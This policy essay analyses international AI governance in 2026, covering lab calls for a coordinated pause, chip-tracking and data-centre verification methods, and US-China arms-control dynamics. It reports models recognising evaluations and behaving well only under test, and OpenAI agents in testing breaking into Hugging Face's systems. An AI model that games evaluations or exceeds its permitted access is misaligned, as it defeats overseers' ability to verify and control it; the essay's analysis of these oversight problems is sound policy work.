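Anthropic went further on 4 June, becoming the first frontier company to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its AI model, Claude, was by then writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic feared that AI systems might soon build their own successors. Its post, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, said it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The post also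 proposed a way to verify that competitors were keeping to the agreement, according to To Vima. Fortune (2026) reported that the proposal depended on several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopping on the same terms.

Four days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action against catastrophic risk, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They reasoned that commercial and national competition is "hard to escape". The first of the three main goals they listed for OpenAI was an automated AI researcher. They believed AI systems might be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. They said they needed such systems to make AI safe, but these systems would also speed up the development that the organisation might have to slow.

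Altman's forum followed in July. In an article about it, Lehane praised a new paper by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and wrote of a "democratic vision for AI". Lehane listed the countries that had joined the G7 for the discussion, including Brazil, India and Kenya, but did not mention China, which he had wanted as a member two months earlier.

At the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

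In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory safety rules in the United States and "compatible international approaches" to deciding when development should slow or stop. Such approaches do not require an international agency. Since 2023, OpenAI has become more willing to discuss stopping development, but less specific about which body would enforce a stop.

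### Why would a company ask for a regulator?

The companies may sincerely want an authority that binds them all. According to Semafor, Amodei and Hassabis both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. A company that paused by itself would lose customers and staff to its rivals, who might build the dangerous system anyway. If every company would rather slow down together than race, each has a selfish reason to want such an authority.

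However, a company commits itself to little by promising to pause only if every other company does. Suppose a pause needs six companies to agree, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all six agree is about 26%, so each could offer to pause while expecting that it probably won't have to.

Money may also have motivated the companies' appeals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days before its June post, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. OpenAI filed at about the same time. A company that warns its technology may soon be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the technology is very powerful. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* took the planned listings as a reason for the appeals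 to be genuine. Safety might lose out once the companies answered to shareholders, so their leaders could have been asking for outside restraint while they still could. The timing is consistent with both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

In July, OpenAI's Lehane argued for a single national standard and warned that states might add their own requirements, creating a patchwork that would be hard to follow. Complying with one standard costs a company less than complying with a different one in each state, and a company that helps write the standard can keep out the parts it likes least. OpenAI also wants a US-led forum that gives access to countries that follow the forum's rules, which would help American companies sell to those countries. Lehane said openly that he wanted the world to build on American AI.

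The most common charge against companies that ask for regulation, that they want to burden smaller rivals, fits OpenAI less well. In September, Lehane wanted the federal rules to apply only to the handful of well-funded companies at the frontier and to leave start-ups alone. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to burden small competitors, it would have asked for rules that covered them, because the same cost is harder for a small company to bear. A safety programme that costs $50 million a year takes 0.5% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. The rules could still deter a newcomer from joining the frontier group.

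Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it most likely that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and carry on anyway, perhaps because each thinks he would use the power more responsibly than his rivals or the Chinese government would. Someone who thinks this way could sincerely want an agency and still refuse any version that might let a rival win.

People within a company may also have different motives. The engineers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" do not run their employers' lobbying, and a chief scientist may lose an argument to the finance department.

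Companies can do some of what they say they want without their rivals' consent. In a 2023 post, OpenAI suggested that companies could voluntarily start doing parts of what an agency might one day require. A company could let outside inspectors see its training records now, and would lose far less by doing so than by pausing. OpenAI took a step in this direction in September, when it endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. Lehane said the company had not backed some of these bills before but had changed its mind after the recent jump in AI capabilities. The change could be sincere, or it could be an attempt to pre-empt stricter laws. How the company responds when an auditor first finds a problem that is expensive to fix will be better evidence of its motives than its essays.

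## Could inspectors find out whether the rules were being broken?

The best-known objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that its inspectors would have nothing to inspect. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium, which inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. They concluded that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI because it is "essentially software-based and general-purpose". They preferred to regulate the release of AI products, much as the United States regulates new medicines.

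Belfield replied that this is true of a finished model but not of training one, which takes scarce chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. He calculated that if training runs kept growing at their recent pace, the largest in 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people. An agency could monitor training, much as the IAEA monitors uranium enrichment.

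Afina and Lewis are right about anyone who already has a copy of an existing model, and Belfield is right about anyone who wants to build a better one. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing, or to spread the work over many sites. So whether inspectors could find out that the rules were being broken depends a good deal on how much computing it takes to break them.

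### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over?

Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a state is keeping its promises. Many of the 24 measure nuclear material, and these are the hardest to transfer. In environmental sampling, for example, an inspector's cloth can pick up particles of enriched uranium, but a chip leaves no such residue after training a forbidden model.

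The IAEA's database of public information could be adapted to AI with almost no changes. Its software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the results. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without any government's permission.

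Voluntary reporting would need some changes to work for AI. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than they have to, for instance about shipments of uranium ore. AI companies already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add cases of misuse and the results of outside audits. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on companies' willingness to report.

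The equivalent of the itemised list of nuclear material at each plant would be a list of the chips, memory and networking equipment in each data centre. Krawec gives this a low rating because no international body has the power to demand such lists. That is a reason to doubt that states will create an agency, but not much evidence of what an agency could do. An agency with the necessary powers would probably find hardware lists the most useful of these three tools, because chips are even easier to account for than plutonium. A measurement error can hide a bomb's worth of plutonium at a large plant, but inspectors can count the chips in a data centre that should have 100,000.

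Counting chips can miss serious violations, though. If plutonium is taken from a store to make a bomb, inspectors can notice that it is missing, but a chip used for a month on a forbidden training run is still in its rack when they arrive. Inspectors would therefore need to know how the chips had been used as well as where they were.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job similarly. An agency must track new chips from the factory, find undeclared existing chips, and make sure the chips it knows about do only permitted work. The paper compares eight sets of proposals and finds that they focused mostly on watching known chips.

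### Keeping track of chips

A registry would give each advanced chip an entry when it left the factory and record every later sale or move. This is feasible because few factories make such chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale, from usable now to speculative. Ansari put registries on the second step, meaning they need some engineering but no new science.

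Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large buildings that held them.

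Inspectors can visit a data centre and check serial numbers, and there is no technical obstacle to starting now. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such visits as highly effective but expensive. They also describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and deceiving inspectors. If the allegations are true, inspectors also need to test that the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them around.

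Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials could also ask an owner to send in a few randomly chosen chips within a day or two. If the owner had secretly sold 10% of a large stock, a request for 20 chips would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the request would cause little disruption. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls.

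A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Researchers have built a rough prototype for NVIDIA's H100 chip, and NVIDIA is developing its own version for newer chips. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and an owner with enough resources might distort the timing.

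Such a system would be cheap, however. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what the IAEA spends on verification. If governments still have no such system in a few years, lack of interest will be a better explanation than lack of technology. The United States has shown some interest. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips.

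### How big a site must inspectors find?

The main proposals set very different limits on training runs. Belfield would start with runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, while MIRI's draft treaty would ban any above 10²⁴. To judge whether inspectors could detect a violation, we need to know how large a data center such runs would require.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴, a single chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or 79 years, to do 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips would take 29 days, and ten thousand would take about three.

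The table applies the same calculation to runs of different sizes. It uses Koopmanschap and Barten's power figures (about one kilowatt per chip) and site descriptions.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | A building with far more cooling equipment than its size would suggest |
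| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | A building with cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre shipping container |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above about 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But it suggests that Belfield's reply works well at his threshold and much less well at MIRI's. A ban at 10²⁴ would require inspectors to find sites about a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect.

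BLOOM, an openly published language model from 2022, needed only a small site for training. The training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of MIRI's limit. Ansari reports that it used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

Newer chips make the problem worse. The H100 dates from 2022, and if its successors did four times as much work each, 250 of them could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. A government could also afford the chips. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million.

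Electricity records could help inspectors, because AI chips draw a lot of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency miners, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide. If inspectors screened 20,000 of them with a method that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, they would get about 1,000 false leads. According to Ansari, nobody has published the real error rate for detecting AI training from power use.

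All this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. About a million chips have no known owner, which sets a rough limit on the size of a secret project. That limit is too high to be reassuring, because 1% of those chips, in one place, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

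People may reveal projects that satellites miss. An exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment work before the IAEA found it. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 64% if 50 people know, but only 10% if five do. Protecting whistleblowers would therefore help most against large projects, which inspectors are more likely to find anyway.

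### What are the chips doing?

Once inspectors find a data centre, they have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. The table gives Ansari's ratings for the main methods.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are there | Usable now | Expensive, and not continuous |
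| Power monitoring | Whether a site does heavy computing | Usable now for rough detection | Can't distinguish AI from work such as climate modelling |
| Analysis of operating data | Whether a training run is probably under way | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it thoroughly against disguise |
| Chip registry | Who should have which chips | Needs engineering | Owners may not report every sale |
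| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering | Work only once the chip is online |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | How a developer trained a model | Needs research | No protocol is yet both secure and efficient |
| Approval codes from several governments | Whether all of them agreed to a run | Speculative | No prototype |

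Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. The tools that work now were mostly designed for cooperative companies or national regulators, but a treaty would have to work between rivals.

Inspectors could use software to detect AI training from data that cloud providers already record, such as how hard each chip is working and how much data it exchanges with others. Programs trained on such records have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the program is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 other jobs. That would be acceptable if inspectors had time to check 60 jobs. A rival government trying to disguise its training would presumably make the program less accurate, but nobody knows by how much.

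A meter inside the chip would give better evidence. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. After those five and a half to eight years, a run of less than 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's best models if training methods kept improving at their recent pace.

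Ansari argues that the meters, like IAEA seals, should show evidence of tampering but don't have to be impossible to break. A state with a specialised laboratory could tamper with a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a state secretly altering the design before the factory makes the chips, because every chip would then have the same hidden flaw.

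In proof of training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights during training and records which data came next. Inspectors later pick a stretch at random, repeat that part of the training and check whether they arrive at the next saved copy. They need to repeat only a small part of the run, but they would need the weights and data, which a developer will not hand to a rival state. One solution is to run the check on a computer that both sides trust.

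### Checking without trusting the other side's chips

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor a data centre from outside its chips. Devices on the cables would calculate a fingerprint, called a hash, of everything that entered or left. Changing the data later would change its hash. Inspectors would keep the hashes while the owner kept the data, so business secrets would stay inside the data centre.

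The inspectors would then pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to put the matching data into a secure facility. Computers there would repeat the original work and report only whether the results matched. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The number of checks would be the same for a data centre of any size.

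Inspectors could add these devices to existing data centres, which is an important advantage over meters inside chips. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, but they have published only a specification. The devices would stop an owner from sending the results of secret work out through the monitored cables, but guards would need to make sure there was no other way out. The devices also would not reveal a data centre that the owner had never declared.

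Inspectors would also have to decide whether a mismatch came from a faulty chip, a mistake in the checking software or deliberate cheating. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a cheater could pass off a violation as a malfunction, and that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. If one check in a million produced a harmless mismatch, a million checks a day would produce about one false alarm a day. The two sides would need to agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches.

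A violator must likewise avoid detection on every day of a secret training run. If the chance of exposure is 5% each day, a 90-day run has only about a 1% chance of staying secret, while a three-day run has an 86% chance. Imperfect inspections can therefore deter long projects much better than short ones, provided that the violator would lose more from exposure than it would gain from the project.

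Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work between rivals. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, found that states could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked. The report was much less hopeful about AI inside mobile devices such as weapons. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the most optimistic experts consulted expected verification hardware to be produced at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

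A trial would narrow that range more than another survey of experts would. The Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. Researchers mostly agree that a minimal first system should include devices that owners could add to existing data centres and a separate computing cluster for checking the records, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a blog post by one of them.

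The lack of a full trial so far is some evidence for the weak version of the designers' limits argument. Governments are neglecting a cheap precaution against a danger they have not yet experienced, although several have said they take it seriously. Other difficulties would remain even if everyone involved were morally better. For example, a thousand chips fit in an ordinary building, so they can be hard for inspectors to find.

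### When computing power is a poor guide to danger

As algorithms improve, inspectors would need to find smaller sites. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the site needed to train a model like today's best in a month would shrink from 100 MW to 10 MW in about two years, and to 1 MW in about four, even if chips did not improve. A 1 MW site is well below the size that satellites can reliably see.

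Developers might not need to keep their chips at a single site either. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether this approach can work for frontier models, which are far larger. If it can, inspectors will have to look for many small groups of chips instead of one large one.

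A model can also become more capable after its main training. Additional training for a particular task typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers and gain abilities that would otherwise have required much more computing to train. An agency that measured only the original training run would miss these gains, as well as those from letting a finished model spend longer computing its answers.

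A company may keep its most capable model for its own staff, so rules that apply only when a product goes on sale would not cover it. This is a weakness in Afina and Lewis's comparison with medicines. An untested drug in a company's laboratory can do little harm to people elsewhere, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still in training and testing.

Afina and Lewis's objection is most convincing when applied to copied weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors have no way to count the copies. Running the model still requires chips, but about 13 H100s have enough memory to hold it, and MIRI's draft would allow a cluster of that size outside monitored sites. Once the weights of a dangerous model have leaked, an agency can do little more than limit how many copies people can run at once.

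An agency could respond by lowering its limit each year. It would then need more inspectors and more intrusive powers to monitor many more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses. Ansari concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting limits on computing and eventually add tests of what models can do.

### Can anyone measure whether a model is dangerous?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers the difficulty of verification the main flaw in the comparison with the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure how enriched a uranium sample is. AI testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, for instance by getting it to break into a practice computer network. But if the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it in the wrong way.

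Repeated tests can normally make inspectors more confident about a model, but they are less informative if the model recognises them as tests. A model that does something dangerous in 5% of situations has about a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 realistic tests without doing so. If it recognises 80 of them as tests and behaves well in those, inspectors can learn only from the other 20, and its chance of passing all 100 rises to 36%. If it recognises every test, inspectors can learn almost nothing from a perfect score about how it will behave elsewhere.

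Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. Testers can try to make the tests more realistic, but more capable models will probably also be better at noticing small differences between a test and real use.

Full access to a model would help inspectors, though less than it would with most other products. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that methods for studying a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to demonstrate its properties to outsiders. Even the company that built the model has trouble verifying many of them. An honest company could therefore give inspectors everything it had and still be unable to show that its model was safe.

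Some of the present weakness is legal, and governments could fix it. Rost points out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. It cannot stop them from releasing a model it considers unsafe. A treaty could give an international agency the power to demand access and block releases. Its testers would then at least see every model, including those that companies kept for internal use.

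The agency could also check that a company had carried out the safety tests it promised. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, can let a tester run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights, though it may not withstand an attack by a government. These checks would catch companies that skipped tests or lied about the results. But officials might come to treat a completed test as proof of safety, as UN officials came to treat elections as proof of peace.

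Negotiators have to choose between rules that inspectors can check and rules that describe what they want to prevent. A ban on training models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is fairly easy to check, but some models below the limit will be dangerous and some above it will be harmless. A ban on building models that could escape human control describes the danger much better, but nobody knows how to check it. Even perfectly altruistic designers would face this choice. They could set the computing limit low enough to leave a wide margin for error, but this would also ban many harmless models.

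The choice would also affect how easily those inspected could dispute the findings. The IAEA had laboratory results that contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. An agency that found 50,000 undeclared chips would have equally clear evidence. But if it suspected that a declared model was dangerous, it might have only test scores, and the company's experts could offer an innocent explanation for each one.

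## Would the United States and China join, and who would act on a violation?

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters, so an agency without them would have little to inspect. Nobody can force either country to join. If one of them joined and then broke the rules, few governments apart from the other would be strong enough to do much about it.

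### What inspections give away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. Countries spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would have produced anyway.

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why arms control agreements are rare, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete, because a country can prove its honesty by letting the other side's inspectors in. But inspectors checking that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, and sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions.

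A made-up example shows how this can happen. A deal is worth 20 points to a country while it lasts. A secret project costs 1 point a month and has a 10% chance each month of producing a weapon worth 100 points. A month of cheating gains 9 points on average, so to deter it, the deal must have at least a 45% chance of ending in any month the country cheats. The weapon would end the deal in the 10% of months when the project succeeded. In the other months, inspectors would have to catch the project about 39% of the time. If the weapon were worth 200 points, they would have to catch it 94% of the time. A country that could safely accept inspections with at most a 60% chance of catching a secret project could make the first deal but not the second.

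Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon. But they assume that inspectors with enough access will see any violation. That is reasonable for missiles but may be false for a rule against dangerous AI models, because even the company that built a model can't reliably tell how it will behave.

Their historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor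 on its own.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the other side refuses the inspections that would reassure them. Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, but the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

### A warship or a cyberweapon?

How much an inspection reveals depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyberweapons, because a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything civilian.

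Satellites can find a very large data centre, so the United States and China could limit the number or size of their largest sites without admitting inspectors. But to learn what the chips are doing, somebody has to check inside, where there may be model weights, training methods, customers' data and perhaps military work.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how this mixture of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their work to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that inspections would have to be very intrusive. It argues that an agreement covering only the development of superintelligence has a better chance.

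Coe and Vaynman's theory also suggests that the two countries would have different reasons to worry about inspections. In the United States, private companies own most of the data centres, and a free press already reports much about them. The Chinese government keeps more secret, so inspectors might learn more there. But American companies lead in frontier AI and have more valuable methods to protect. Equipment that checks a data centre's records without revealing them would help with both problems, so it has political value beyond what its engineering cost suggests.

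Even talks can raise the same suspicion. In July 2026, former US officials recommended AI safety talks as a way to give Washington insight into China's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials who read that would have a good reason to say less in the talks.

### How belief in the danger changes the race

Whether the two countries want an agreement depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose each can race or hold back. Leaving catastrophe aside, each scores 10 points if both hold back and 6 if both race. If only one races, it scores 15 and its rival scores 0. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, which is one and a half times as likely if both race as if only one does.

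The table shows one country's average score under three beliefs about the danger. The other country's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 13 | −2 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8% | 10 | 7 | −8 | −6 | Assurance |
| 20% | 10 | −5 | −20 | −24 | None: both hold back |

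In the top row, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only a penalty or a reward can solve it. In the middle row, a country wants to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. This is an assurance problem, and good inspections may be enough to solve it. In the bottom row, neither country wants to race, so they hardly need a treaty.

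With these scores, countries face a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of catastrophe passes 5%, then an assurance problem until it reaches 12%. Within that second range, the higher the chance of catastrophe, the less a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. At 6%, it should hold back only if it is at least 75% confident that its rival will do the same, but at 8%, 40% confidence is enough.

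The limits of moral cognition can therefore change what looks like a pure conflict of interest. A leader affected by scope neglect might treat the 100-point loss as a 30-point loss. He would keep seeing a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of catastrophe reached about 17%, rather than 5%. His advisers would be right to say he was responding to incentives, but he would have misjudged them.

Both leaders also have to be worried. If one believes the top row and the other the middle row, the first will race regardless, and the second will then race as well. Convincing the more cautious government that AI is even more dangerous would not stop the other from racing. If the cautious government put the chance of catastrophe above 12%, it would hold back even if its rival raced, which would make a catastrophe less likely but let the rival get ahead.

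President Trump has often talked as if the top row were correct. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. It is hard to know how far statements like Trump's reflect what leaders believe, because a government that wants to race has a reason to play down the danger.

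### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 22 September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), head of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute. Three days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and calls all of it "super intelligence", so the dialogue isn't specifically about systems cleverer than people. China's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an AI dialogue.

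Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but neither country explained which incidents were serious enough to report, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

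The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

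In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, then said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency, reported the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would be an objection to international rules in particular. Opposition to either kind of regulation would make an international agency harder to establish. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

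Bessent said afterwards that the presidents did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, which remains unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether officials held the promised November round of the dialogue.

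Other governments were more willing to make promises. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

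| Measure, autumn 2026 | Who made it | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on human control | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | AI stays under human control | Political promise |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Talks and warnings | Political promise |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Voluntary |
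| Human role in military AI | United States and China | No major military action by AI alone | Political promise, as Bessent described it |
| Global framework within a year | Guterres | Common rules and independent oversight | Proposal |
| Limits on chips and remote access | United States | Companies restrict China's access | Binding under US law |

The only binding measure in the table was imposed by one rival on the other. China has said that it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, as Xinhua reported in September, and that it is willing to keep talking to the United States. That sounds more favourable to an agency than Trump's position, but China gives up little by supporting a UN body that the United States opposes, and it could support one without opening Chinese data centres to it.

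A channel with no legal force can still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick, credible warning from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But whoever sent it would have to know what the agents were doing, and OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had contained it.

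### Did the Hugging Face attack produce an institution?

Several policymakers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed believed that nothing would change until a disaster happened. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a serious warning but not a disaster, so it is a partial test of that belief.

Companies reacted first. Within weeks, more than 1,200 AI workers signed the request for tools to pace development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown as a precaution but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

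Governments mostly responded with meetings and declarations. Twenty-two countries adopted their declaration on human control in the same week that the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, then briefed the Security Council. The United States and China had their incident channel by the end of that week.

The two countries had agreed in May, two months before the attack, to talk about AI, so they would probably have held some kind of dialogue anyway. The channel is more likely to have resulted from the attack.

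The US government had also shown before the attack that it could restrict AI quickly. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Officials acted with few published rules and little transparency. The administration's objection to an international agency is therefore at least partly about who would control AI.

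The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an only partly encouraging comparison. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The AI channel took only about two months. But the treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Even after coming close to nuclear war, they agreed only to the limits that each could monitor for itself, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict.

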